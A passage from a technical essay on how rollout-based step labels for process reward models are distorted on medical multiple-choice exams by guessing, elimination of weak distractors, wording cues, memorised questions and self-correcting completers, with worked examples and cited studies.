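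The larger difficulty is that $g$ is unknown. If a completer can narrow the choice to three options, a worthless prefix has a value of 0.33, and a correction that assumes $g$ is 0.2 only lowers it to 0.17. When the completer has favourite options, the correction is wrong on every question. In the example above, the worthless prefixes have values of 0.9 on one-fifth of the questions and 0.025 on the rest, which the correction changes to 0.875 and −0.22. These average to zero, so the correction works for a score over the whole exam, but a PRM learns from labels on individual steps. To estimate $g$ directly, a clinician would have to read rollouts, pick out those with unsound reasoning and count how many of them end on the key.

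The developer can avoid assuming a value for $g$ by measuring how often the completer reaches the keyed answer from the question alone. Each step's label is then its gain, $v - v_0$, where $v_0$ is this baseline rate and $v$ is the rate after the step. If the completer favours the keyed answer for no good reason and gives it 90% of the time, $v_0$ is 0.9. A worthless step leaves the rate at 0.9, so its gain is zero. This is the only remedy so far that deals with repeated guesses.

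But $v_0$ includes knowledge as well as luck. If the completer reasons correctly about gout and kidney disease without help, its hit rate is also 0.9, and a sound first step gains nothing either. The gain measures whether a step helped this completer, not whether the step is sound. A false step can also help, as when the allopurinol claim raised the value from 0.7 to 0.75. Such small gains are hard to tell from chance, because the difference between two estimates from eight rollouts each has a standard error of up to 0.25.

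Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, also measure the hit rate from the bare question, which they call the completer's self-confidence, but they divide by it. SCAN stands for self-denoising Monte Carlo annotation, and it aims to clean up rollout labels without help from a stronger model. For steps close to the first one with no hits, it replaces the hard label with

$$y = \min\left(\frac{v}{v_0},\,1\right).$$

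Dividing by the completer's baseline success rate is meant to offset the completer's weakness. If it solves a problem only 40% of the time and still succeeds 30% of the time after some step, the label is 0.75, which reflects better than the raw 30% how little the step hurt its chances. This reduces false negatives. On a guessed question, however, a worthless step gets a perfect label, the same flaw as in the ratio rule of Sun and colleagues.

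Ding and colleagues based their method, SCAN, on a study of where errors in rollout labels occur. They ran four completers on 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people had marked the first error. When a completer placed the error too early, it was usually on a problem it seldom solved. Flawed solutions that it passed as error-free were less common on problems it solved at least three-quarters of the time. SCAN therefore favours problems that the completer often solves (those with high "self-confidence") and accepts their correct solutions as positive examples without testing individual steps. In mathematics, a PRM trained on 101,000 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer scored an average F1 of 56.8 at finding first errors, compared with 56.5 for one trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues.

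Both shortcuts can fail on an exam. A completer that happens to favour the keyed answer has high self-confidence even if it cannot solve the question. If it answered the gout question correctly often enough, SCAN would also accept the whole gout chain as a positive example, including its false third step.

### Requiring more hits

One hit is weak evidence that a step is good, so a developer might require two, three or four. The next table shows how often a step would count as good under each threshold, with eight rollouts and five options. Two columns cover worthless prefixes, one with fresh guesses and the other with the favourite-option example. The last column covers a sound step on a hard question, where the completer reaches the key by reasoning one time in five and otherwise guesses afresh.

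| Hits required | Worthless, fresh guesses | Worthless, favourite option | Sound step, hard question |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 83% | 35% | 97% |
| 2 | 50% | 21% | 85% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 32% |

A threshold of four hits nearly eliminates fresh guesses, but it also rejects two-thirds of the sound steps. When the completer guesses a favourite option, raising the threshold above two hits has almost no effect. The remaining 20% are the questions where that favourite is the key, and any threshold below eight hits would make little difference to them.

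Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* that raising the threshold made the PRM worse. Their training data had 16 rollouts per step on problems that combine images and text. Measured against human step labels, one of their two PRMs reached an F1 of 65.1 with a threshold of one hit, 64.3 with two, 63.0 with three, and 61.5 with soft labels. The second PRM also did worse as the threshold rose, and worst with soft labels. They suggest that a stricter threshold mislabels sound steps on hard problems, and that soft labels make a PRM fit the sampling noise. These results are weak evidence about thresholds high enough to matter on an exam. With five options and 16 rollouts, a prefix that leaves the model guessing at random gets 3.2 hits on average, and it passes a threshold of three hits 65% of the time.

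The same paper has a noise model for steps with few hits. Each step has a true hit rate $r$, which varies between steps according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters $a$ and $b$. Given $r$, the number of hits in $N$ rollouts follows a binomial distribution. After $k$ hits, Bayes' rule gives an updated beta distribution for $r$, with parameters $a+k$ and $b+N-k$. The developer chooses a lowest acceptable hit rate $\tau$, and the probability that the step falls short of it is

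$$\eta(k) = P(r < \tau \mid k) = I_\tau(a+k,\; b+N-k),$$

where $I_\tau$ is the share of the updated distribution that lies below $\tau$. Suppose that all hit rates are equally likely beforehand ($a = b = 1$), that $N$ is 16 and that $\tau$ is 0.4. With one hit, the step falls short with a probability of 99.8%. With four hits the probability is 87%, and with eight it is 20%.

For exams, the starting distribution should put extra weight near the guessing rate, and also near 0 and 1 if the completer strongly favours particular answers. Even with this distribution, the model estimates only whether the hit rate is high enough. A worthless prefix with 15 hits out of 16 really does have a high hit rate, so its $\eta$ would be less than one in 100,000.

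Li and colleagues use hit counts to choose whole reasoning chains for training and leave the labels as they are. If $p$ is the share of steps in a chain with at least one hit, and $R$ is the average soft label of those steps, the chain's score is

$$\left[\,p(1-p) + 0.05\,\right] R.$$

The first factor favours chains that mix good and bad labels, and the second favours chains whose good labels rest on many hits. One of the PRMs reached an F1 of 65.5 when trained on the top-scoring tenth of the data, slightly higher than when trained on all of it. Choosing chains by $R$ alone, which favours high hit counts, did worse than choosing at random.

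On an exam, this score would be low for many guessed chains. A chain of fresh guesses, with 16 rollouts per step, would score about 0.02. A chain with three steps at 0.9 and a fourth at zero would score 0.21. The score also offers some protection against favourite options, since a chain with values of 0.9 throughout gets only 0.045 because it contains no bad labels. For the same reason, the gout chain and many sound chains on easy questions would also score low. Any false step in a chain that scores well would keep its good label.

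### Changing the options

Developers can also lower $g$ itself by adding answer options. Going from five options to ten halves $g$ under blind guessing, although a worthless prefix still has a 57% chance of reaching the correct answer at least once in eight rollouts. An added distractor helps only if the completer would sometimes pick it. A completer that strongly favours indomethacin will still favour it when the list includes nine other drugs.

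Shuffling the options between rollouts helps if the completer's preference is for a position. A completer that tends to answer C will then match the key about one time in five on every five-option question. Its guesses become independent across rollouts, so the classical correction can account for them. The developer also has to change the letters in the prefix to match the new order. Step 2 of the gout chain includes the claim that C is a poor choice, which would be false if prednisone moved to C.

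Shuffling the options has no effect if the model's preference is for an option's content. Some evidence suggests that models have such preferences. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong picked the same distractor 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often about an attractive wrong option. Rewording the prompt may not help either. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that small models can be "reliably wrong" on medical questions, giving the same incorrect answer to every version of the prompt. A more demanding test is to change the answer choices, which *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) does to check whether a model's answers are consistent.

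Using several completers is better than taking more rollouts from one, but the gain is limited. In the numerical estimation questions, errors correlated at 0.591 between different models and 0.906 within one model. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer, so two strong completers may tend to pick many of the same options.

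The most drastic change is to remove the options. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing the options on test-time reinforcement learning, a related method that trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the provisional label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward. This had worked well in mathematics, but on medical multiple-choice questions they found that it raised average accuracy only slightly, did not improve the accuracy of the majority vote, and made the answers much less varied.

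To find out whether medicine itself was the cause, researchers took problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and presented each one both in its original format, where the model writes its own answer, and with four answer options. The questions, the model and the training procedure stayed the same. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and then collapsed.

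They explain the difference by what happens when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and eight rollouts give 15, 15, 15, 12, 7, 9, 20 and 31. The provisional label is 15, so three wrong rollouts are rewarded and the correct one isn't. The other four are also wrong and rightly get no reward, so half the rewards are correct even though the label isn't. With four options, there are only three wrong answers to choose from. If five rollouts pick the same wrong option, one picks the correct option and two pick other wrong options, only two of the eight rewards are correct.

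Fan and colleagues call this effect the protection gap, which is the accuracy of the rewards minus the accuracy of the provisional labels. It was +0.246 with free-form answers and +0.001 with four options. Since the mathematics was identical, the difference came from the number of possible answers, not the difficulty of medicine.

These figures are for majority-vote labels. A true answer key removes the worst of the problem, because rollouts that agree on indomethacin get no credit when the keyed answer is prednisone, however many there are. The collapse that Fan and colleagues saw depends on rewarding the model for agreeing with its own mistakes, so it doesn't carry over directly. The +0.246 figure also doesn't measure how many false positives a developer would avoid by removing the options from a keyed exam.

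Different lines of reasoning still collide on a few answers. With a true key, these collisions are harmful only on the correct option. One rollout may reach prednisone through a false claim that the patient is allergic to indomethacin, another through a misreading of the crystals, and a third through sound reasoning. All three end on D and count equally. Free-form mathematics problems have few such collisions, so $g$ stays close to zero there.

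Training can reinforce a lucky guess. MedS3 trains its model on reasoning chains whose answers matched the key, then runs the search again. If a question appears in both rounds, a model that guessed D correctly in the first can come to choose D consistently in the second, and the repeated correct answers would look like knowledge.

Free-form answers also have a drawback, because the grading program has to accept a correct answer in any wording. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that in mathematics such a program's mistakes tend to affect many rollouts on the same problem. The mistakes correlated at 0.53, so eight rollouts carried as much information about grading errors as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero where only simple formatting differed and reached 0.69 for some answers with a more complex structure. A correct answer to the gout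 question could be worded as "prednisone", "oral corticosteroids" or "a short course of steroids". A program that accepts only the first would mark the other two wrong in every rollout that used them.

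## Separating sound exclusion from easy elimination of options

When a grading program checks only the answer letter, a completer can get it right without working out the answer. It can eliminate the options that look wrong and guess among the rest, which raises its hit rate whether the reasons for eliminating those options were good or bad.

### How crossing out options raises the hit rate

An option is live if the completer might still pick it. If a prefix contains nothing that points to the right treatment but leaves $m$ live options, including the key, a completer that guesses evenly among them has a hit rate of $1/m$. In a five-option question, crossing out the distractors one at a time raises the rate from 0.20 to 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1.

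The table shows how this affects a fairly strict rule that labels a step good if at least five of eight rollouts reach the answer in the key. The last column is for a useful prefix, from which the completer reaches that answer by reasoning half the time and otherwise guesses among the options not yet eliminated.

| Live options | Hit rate from guessing | Worthless prefix passes | Useful prefix passes |
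|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.0% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.7% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 8.8% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 36% | 89% |

A useful prefix is 24 times as likely to pass as a worthless one when four options remain plausible, but only about 2.4 times as likely when two do. The same rule can therefore label steps well on one question and poorly on another, even if both list five options.

Rules based on changes in value don't separate sound exclusion from easy elimination. In a chain that only crosses out distractors, the value never falls, so the MedS3 rule and Sun and colleagues' ratio rule would both mark every step as good. A label based on the gain in hit rate also depends on the order of the steps. Ruling out ceftriaxone adds 0.05 to the hit rate if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes last, although it is equally true either way.

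Exam statistics suggest that many questions have few plausible options. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* (Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs, 2010) examined 737 five-option questions from Swiss federal medical exams. About 68% of the distractors attracted fewer than 5% of candidates, and 31.5% attracted fewer than 1%. On 63% of the questions, at most one distractor attracted 5% or more. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009) found at most one functioning distractor in 47% of 514 four-option questions from nursing tests.

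These figures come from students, and many of the Swiss candidates knew the answers. If 98% of candidates choose the key, no distractor can reach 5%. The rarely chosen distractors also tended to attract weaker candidates, so a weak completer may pick from more of the options than a good medical student would. Developers can check this by running the completer on the question without any reasoning steps and counting how often it picks each wrong option. Expert opinion is a less reliable guide. Rogausch and colleagues asked 37 clinicians to mark the least plausible option. On questions with an option that fewer than 1% of candidates had chosen, an average of 64% of the clinicians marked such an option.

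In MedQA's four-option version, the number of plausible options depends on which distractor is missing. Deleting ceftriaxone from the gout question would hardly affect a completer that never picks it, but deleting indomethacin could leave prednisone as the only plausible answer.

### When an exclusion is sound

A developer can't label every exclusion as bad, because doctors rule things out too. In *Dual processing theory and experts' reasoning* (2015), Durning, Dong and colleagues had 22 board-certified internists answer 32 questions from US licensing and board exams, then explain their thinking aloud. In some explanations, the internists compared possible answers explicitly, for example by saying that the answer was B or C and that certain findings favoured B. In others, they described recognising a familiar pattern. Explicit comparison, alone or combined with pattern recognition, appeared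 in 37% of the explanations for correct answers.

Comparison alone was more common when the answer was wrong (16%) than when it was right (7%). Doctors may turn to comparison when they don't recognise a case, so this doesn't show that it is a bad method. Language models can also use real knowledge when they work from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes models that saw only the options and recalled relevant facts or pointed out inaccurate statements, although they also used superficial cues.

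On the gout question, the developer has to judge each exclusion separately. The table lists four possible exclusions and the hit rate after each. One completer starts by guessing evenly among all five options, with a hit rate of 0.20, and the other starts by guessing evenly between indomethacin and prednisone, with a hit rate of 0.50.

| Exclusion | Medical judgement | Even guessing | Torn between C and D |
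|---|---|---:|---:|
| Indomethacin could further damage his kidneys, so C is out. | Sound | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic and doesn't treat gout, so B is out. | True, but B was implausible | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Patients with kidney disease must never take allopurinol, so A is out. | False, though A is wrong | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Prednisone would damage his kidneys, so D is out. | False, and D is the key | 0 | 0 |

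Rollouts detect the false claim about prednisone because it rules out the keyed answer, but they miss the false claim about allopurinol. The second completer's score rises more when a step rules out indomethacin, the only distractor it sometimes chooses, than when a step rules out ceftriaxone. But the reason given for ruling out indomethacin doesn't affect the score, so the false statement "Indomethacin does not relieve pain" would produce the same jump to 1.00.

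The remark about ceftriaxone is harmless but shows little understanding of gout. If every distractor were that implausible, a chain could reach prednisone without any knowledge of how to treat an attack. A better reason to exclude ceftriaxone is that, although an infected joint can look like gout, the clean Gram stain makes infection less likely. Saying that the stain rules out infection would go too far, because Gram stains miss many infected joints. All these versions eliminate option B, so telling them apart requires reading the reasons.

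Yun and colleagues had human annotators check each step's accuracy, usefulness and logic. The allopurinol claim is inaccurate, while the remark about ceftriaxone is accurate but adds little.

### Wrong reasons behind correct answers

In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct answers come with unsound exclusions. They selected 123 questions from Spain's residency exam, which doctors take to get a specialty training post. Each question had a published commentary by physicians that discussed at least two of the answer options.

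Four open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters answered these questions. For each option, a model had to state whether to mark it and give a one-sentence clinical reason. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each reason with the physician's comment and classified it as the same, different but valid, or wrong. Reasons counted as wrong if they were false, irrelevant, unsupported or too vague. The researchers excluded 15 questions where the physician's answer differed from the key, leaving 108.

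The table shows how many correct answers came with at least one distractor rejected for a wrong reason. The confidence gap is the model's average confidence in those answers minus its average confidence in correct answers with only sound rejections. Confidence is the probability the model gave its chosen option when asked for only the option number.

| Model | Correct answers assessed | With a wrong reason | 95% interval | Confidence gap |
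|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% | 27–51% | +0.020 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% | 12–29% | +0.014 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% | 9–25% | +0.005 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% | 7–24% | −0.004 |

One question described an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips had recently become clubbed. MedGemma chose the keyed answer, lung cancer, but rejected pulmonary fibrosis because it is not usually associated with clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, and the physician rejected it because it wouldn't produce clubbing so suddenly. As with the allopurinol claim, the model was right to reject the option, but a doctor who believed the model's reason could miss fibrosis in another patient.

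The models' confidence didn't reveal these errors. Only Qwen3-14B showed a clear difference in confidence, and it was slightly more confident when it had given a wrong reason. Filters that keep only confident answers are therefore unlikely to remove these errors.

The percentages are rough. No physician checked the judge's grades, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that it sometimes misread negatively worded options. In one question, an option stated that a patient with advanced diabetic kidney disease was unlikely to have heavy protein loss in the urine. Gemma rejected it because heavy loss is common at that stage, which was also the physician's reason. The judge still marked Gemma's reason wrong, and made the same mistake when grading two of the other three models. Such errors make the rates too high. But the judge could only grade options that the physician had discussed, so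 it may have missed other bad reasons.

The samples are too small to rank the models precisely. After correction for multiple comparisons, Qwen3-8B was significantly worse than the two 27-billion-parameter models, and no other difference was significant. MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma, but its extra training had no detectable effect on the rate. Asking for reasons also lowered Gemma's accuracy on these questions, from 77% when it gave only an option number to 62% when it had to discuss every option.

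These percentages show that labeling by outcome would have marked as correct a fair number of reasoning chains with bad exclusions. They are not estimates of $g$, because they cover only correct answers.

### Tests of reasoning by elimination

In an early experiment, reported in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) reduced questions about science and common sense to two options each and asked models to choose either the correct option or the incorrect one. Both tasks need the same information, but every model did worse at choosing the incorrect option, on every dataset. Smaller models often scored below 50%. When Llama 2 models eliminated options one after another from full questions, their accuracy fell with each round.

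Those models are now obsolete, and the gap was already narrower for the larger ones. The test is still useful, because a developer can run it on any completer before trusting the completer's exclusions.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical test that depends even more on elimination. The test used 68 MedQA questions in which "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option, and a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. A model that can rule out every distractor should still get the question right. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 93% to 84%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%.

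Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. Some of it may instead come from a bias against choosing an option worded "none of the others". Either way, the result calls for caution about the Spanish exam study, because its judge was also Llama 3.3 70B. That judge had an easier task, though, since it could compare each reason with a physician's comment.

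### Weak and strong distractors in training

Elimination causes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model earns a reward for each correct answer. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, describe the probability of a correct answer after flawed reasoning as a mixture:

$$g = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing. The term $s$ is the model's systematic preference for the keyed option over the distractors, despite its flawed reasoning. Weak distractors raise $s$ because the model can easily reject them.

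Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.5, $s$ is 0.6 and there are five options. Then $g$ is 0.4. Increasing the number of options to ten without changing $s$ would lower $g$ only to 0.35. Keeping five options but using stronger distractors that reduce $s$ to 0.2 would lower $g$ to 0.2.

Guo and colleagues took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many subjects, and randomly removed distractors to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained two small models on each of the five versions, including the original, and tested them on all five. The models generally did best when trained with the same number of options as in the test, or close to it. On ten-option questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.4% after training with two options and 58.6% after training with ten. On two-option questions, it scored 80.3% after training with two options and 77.0% after training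 with ten.

They then trained models on two-option questions and varied which distractor they kept. They measured a distractor's strength by how often a model chose it when answering the full question incorrectly. The table shows accuracy on ten-option questions when each model's own mistakes determined which distractor was weakest or strongest.

| Distractor kept | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
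| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Weak distractors clearly did harm, but the strongest were only slightly better than random ones. With the weakest distractors, the models wrote shorter answers and soon got many questions right on every attempt, which fits the idea that these questions required less reasoning.

Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate the effect of the number of options. That may be true for accuracy, but for step labels, the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning matters more. Using a judge model and human verification, they found that this rate fell from 24.1% of sampled responses with two options to 9.5% with ten. More options can therefore make the reward much more reliable even when accuracy hardly improves.

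Their own method uses a language model to propose new distractors, then has the model that will later be trained answer the question several times. It keeps the new distractors that this model sometimes picks and later replaces the weakest with stronger candidates. After seven rounds, it selects the version of the question with the most working distractors, breaking ties by choosing the one the model answers correctly least often. In a sample of MedQA responses, this reduced the rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 26% to 11%.

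Training on the rewritten MedQA questions raised average accuracy over five medical tests to 42.6% for Qwen2 7B and 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's headline gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points are over the untrained models, while the gains over training on the original questions were 1.7 and 2.5 points. Guo and colleagues repeated the runs to show that the gains were stable. But in the repeated runs, training on the original questions averaged 39.3% and 48.6%, which almost exactly matches the untrained models' scores in the main results. It is therefore unclear whether the 1.7 and 2.5 point gains are stable.

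### Keeping the options or removing them

Some developers avoid the problem by discarding multiple-choice questions or making them open-ended. Guo and colleagues argue that this wastes distractors that experts wrote to catch common misunderstandings. A model that picks indomethacin for the gout patient gets no reward and can learn from that specific mistake. Rewriting a question can also change its meaning. In their experiments, both Qwen and Llama did better with the improved multiple-choice questions than with any of three methods that removed the options, by at least 1.7 points on average for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama.

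This comparison favours keeping the options, because most of the tests were also multiple-choice, and Guo and colleagues had shown that training in the same format as the test helps. On PubMedQA, which they treat as a short-answer test, Llama scored 78.8% after training on rewritten open questions and 77.6% after training with the improved distractors. They don't report how often flawed reasoning reached the correct answer once the options were removed.

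Their case for keeping the options is reasonable if the goal is a model that does well on exams, but it is weaker for labelling steps, where the aim is to find out whether the reasoning is sound. An open question has no options to eliminate, and Fan and colleagues' mathematics experiment showed how much a short list of answers can distort rewards.

### Ways to reduce the credit for elimination

A developer who keeps the options can replace weak distractors with stronger ones. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), a language model follows chains of related medical facts to write options that are plausible but wrong. *MedQA-MM* (2026) instead uses a model to edit distractors that are easy to reject because of absolute wording, making the smallest change that removes the clue and leaving the question stem and correct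 answer unchanged.

The main danger is that a stronger distractor may also be a correct answer. Guo and colleagues had a model check whether each new option meant exactly the same as the key. It found duplicates in 222 of 5,000 sampled questions, such as "thiamine" where the key was "vitamin B1". But a steroid injection into the toe joint, added as an option for the gout patient, would pass this check because it doesn't mean the same as prednisone. Many doctors would consider it an equally good treatment, so a clinician should review new distractors.

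Model-written distractors can also introduce a new clue. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that model-written distractors resemble each other more than they resemble human-written ones. If a human writes the key and a model writes every distractor, the key may stand out. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends writing all the options the same way. It cites a benchmark with mixed authorship on which models do unusually well when given only the options.

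Stronger distractors also make some sound steps fail. In the first table, going from two live options to four cuts the pass rate from 36% to 2.7% for worthless prefixes, but also from 89% to 65% for useful ones. A stricter threshold would reject even more useful prefixes. With two live options, requiring seven hits instead of five would pass only 3.5% of worthless prefixes, but only 37% of useful ones.

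Another approach is to keep the reasoning chain but relabel its steps with the options hidden. The developer removes the list and the option letters, has the completer write a free-text answer, and compares it with the keyed answer. Ruling out ceftriaxone, allopurinol and probenecid then no longer leaves a choice between two drugs. A sound exclusion can still help, because the warning about indomethacin and the kidneys also applies to similar drugs that were never on the list. If a step's value drops sharply without the options, much of its original value probably came from them.

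This comparison would flag steps that depend on the list, but it wouldn't show whether they are true. The allopurinol claim might have little effect on an open answer and so keep a high soft label. Some sound steps would also get lower labels if the completer named another acceptable treatment that the grading program didn't recognise.

Yun and colleagues try to limit elimination when a model writes the chains. Their prompt for multiple-choice questions includes the instruction "Do not analyze individual options in a single step", which their prompt for open questions leaves out. They don't explain the instruction or test its effect. It may encourage a model to reason from the patient's findings, but it could also discourage sound exclusions such as the one about indomethacin. A model can also still eliminate options without writing down that it did so.

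For labelling, it may be better to allow exclusions but require a separate step for each, including the medical reason. A physician or a judge model with access to medical references can then directly check a claim such as the one about allopurinol.

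## Detecting answers reached by cues, memory or self-correction

Checking a step's medical reason shows whether the reason is true, but not whether the completer used it. A completer can reach the keyed option by using a clue in the wording, by having memorized the question from its training data, or by correcting an error in the step. In all three cases, the rollout still counts as a hit for the step.

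Suppose that a share $b$ of the rollouts bypass the step in one of these ways and reach the key at a rate $h$, whatever the step contains. The others depend on the step and reach the key at a rate $u$. The expected soft label is

$$v = b\,h + (1-b)\,u.$$

Suppose a sound step has $u = 0.9$ and a false one has $u = 0.2$. If no rollouts bypass them, their labels differ by 0.7. If 80% of rollouts bypass them, and those rollouts reach the keyed answer 95% of the time, the labels are 0.94 and 0.80. This gap of 0.14 is about the standard error of one label from eight rollouts, and almost every step of either kind gets a hard label of 1.

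### Cues in the wording and the options

Educators call students test-wise when they can gain marks from the wording of a question without knowing the subject. The correct option may be the longest, or the only one that fits the question grammatically. Wrong options may contain words such as "always" or "never", which make a medical statement easy to reject. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check benchmarks for such flaws against a 19-rule list that educators have used for about two decades.

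The simplest test for cues is to hide the question stem and see whether a model can still answer. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only the four options, chose the correct one 35.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In medical ethics it reached 46.8%. The correct options there often contained phrases such as "informed consent", and the model could reject an option such as withholding information from a patient without seeing the question.

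An even cruder method that ignores the question also beats chance. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, picked whichever option had most often been the correct answer in MedMCQA's training data and scored 28.1%. Short answers such as drug names recur so often in MedMCQA that almost two-thirds of the training questions Mantha kept share an answer with another question.

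*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* warns that a model that succeeds without the stem may have worked out the missing question and answered it, rather than exploited a flaw in the options. The gout question offers allopurinol, indomethacin, prednisone and probenecid, so a model could easily guess that it is about gout. *BenchMarker* therefore asks three models to answer from the options alone and to guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the models get the answer right and their guess differs from the real question. Its judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of items. But some of the right answers will be lucky guesses, so a flag on a single question is weak evidence.

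The distinction matters less for step labels, because a completer that works out the question from the options bypasses the step even though it uses real knowledge.

A stronger test removes one cue without changing the medical content. *MedQA-MM* did this with 306 questions about medical images in which the correct option was clearly longer or more specific than the distractors. GPT-5.4 edited the options to remove this difference, and models then answered each version 20 times. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points on average. The models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often, as one would expect if they had been relying on length. But the edits may also have made those distractors more medically plausible. Because the researchers chose questions with this flaw, the average effect over a whole exam would be smaller.

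Another cue is an association between an option and the words in the stem. Mantha tested this with a model that turns the question and each option into lists of numbers and picks the closest option, without writing any reasoning. The best version answered 46.0% of 3,842 MedMCQA questions correctly. Accuracy fell to chance when Mantha paired questions with the options of other questions, so the above-chance accuracy came from the match between question and option.

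The same model scored 48.7% on ordinary questions but only 34.9% on those containing words such as "except", "not" or "false". In an "except" question, three of the four options fit the topic and the key is the one that doesn't, so choosing by association works poorly. Some associations are real medical knowledge, such as the link between needle-shaped crystals and gout. But a completer that answers by association would reach the key from almost any prefix, so its labels would be weak evidence about the steps. Comparing its hit rates on ordinary and negative questions is an easy way to check for this problem.

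### Memorised questions

MedQA and MedMCQA have been public for years, along with their answer keys, so many models have probably been trained on the questions. If a completer has memorized an answer, even an empty prefix scores high. Better distractors may not help, since the completer can still output "prednisone" whatever the other options are.

Researchers can't directly measure memorization without access to a model's training data. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested for it indirectly on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set written for US exam preparation. They showed models the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. A separate model judged whether the result matched the original. The two strongest models succeeded on about 26% of questions and the weakest on 9%.

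Models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them. The gap suggests memory, though distinctive options also make a question easier to infer, and easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. For every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct, at 56% to 71% of the total.

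Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity doesn't account for most of the scores. That seems likely, but their test can miss memorised questions. A model might recognise the gout case and recall its answer without being able to write the case from a list of five drugs. Recognition is the relevant ability in labelling, because the completer is given the full stem.

An exam held after a model's release gives cleaner evidence about memorisation. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four models on the Spanish residency exam of January 2026, which none of them could have seen in training. All four scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher on it than on exams from earlier years. The researchers found no sign of memorisation, but there were only 194 new questions, and an easier exam could have hidden a small effect.

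MedQA dates from 2020, so it can't be used for such a comparison with current models. MedBullets collects questions posted since April 2022, and all 14 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on it than on MedQA. The gap could come from memory, but MedBullets is modeled on the later, more clinical stages of the US exam, so it may just be harder.

Before using new questions, a developer can search the web to check whether they already appear there. *BenchMarker* automates the search and uses a model to check whether the question appears in the results. Human annotators agreed with 86% of the matches it reported, but it missed many questions that they had found online. A search that finds no match therefore doesn't guarantee that a question is new.

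### Completers that correct the step

A completer with strong medical knowledge can still reach the correct answer after a false step, and current models score very well on medical exams. In September 2026, the best two models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison scored 94.7% on MedQA, compared with the 87% the paper gives for human experts. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores of 95.6% to 97.2% for four models on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exam.

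Small models score nearly as well as larger ones. Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run for millions of rollouts, scored 91.9% on MedQA. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison, all twelve models correctly answered the same 47% of questions across the four benchmarks.

From a baseline hit rate of 94.7%, even a perfect step can add only 5.3 points on average, which is less than the standard error of about 8 points for a label from eight rollouts. False steps can still lower the hit rate, but only if the completer follows them.

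Xie and colleagues try not to credit a step when a rollout reaches the right answer by correcting that step. A judge model reads every rollout that reached the right answer and looks for text that revises or rejects the step being labelled. If it finds any, the rollout counts as a miss for that step.

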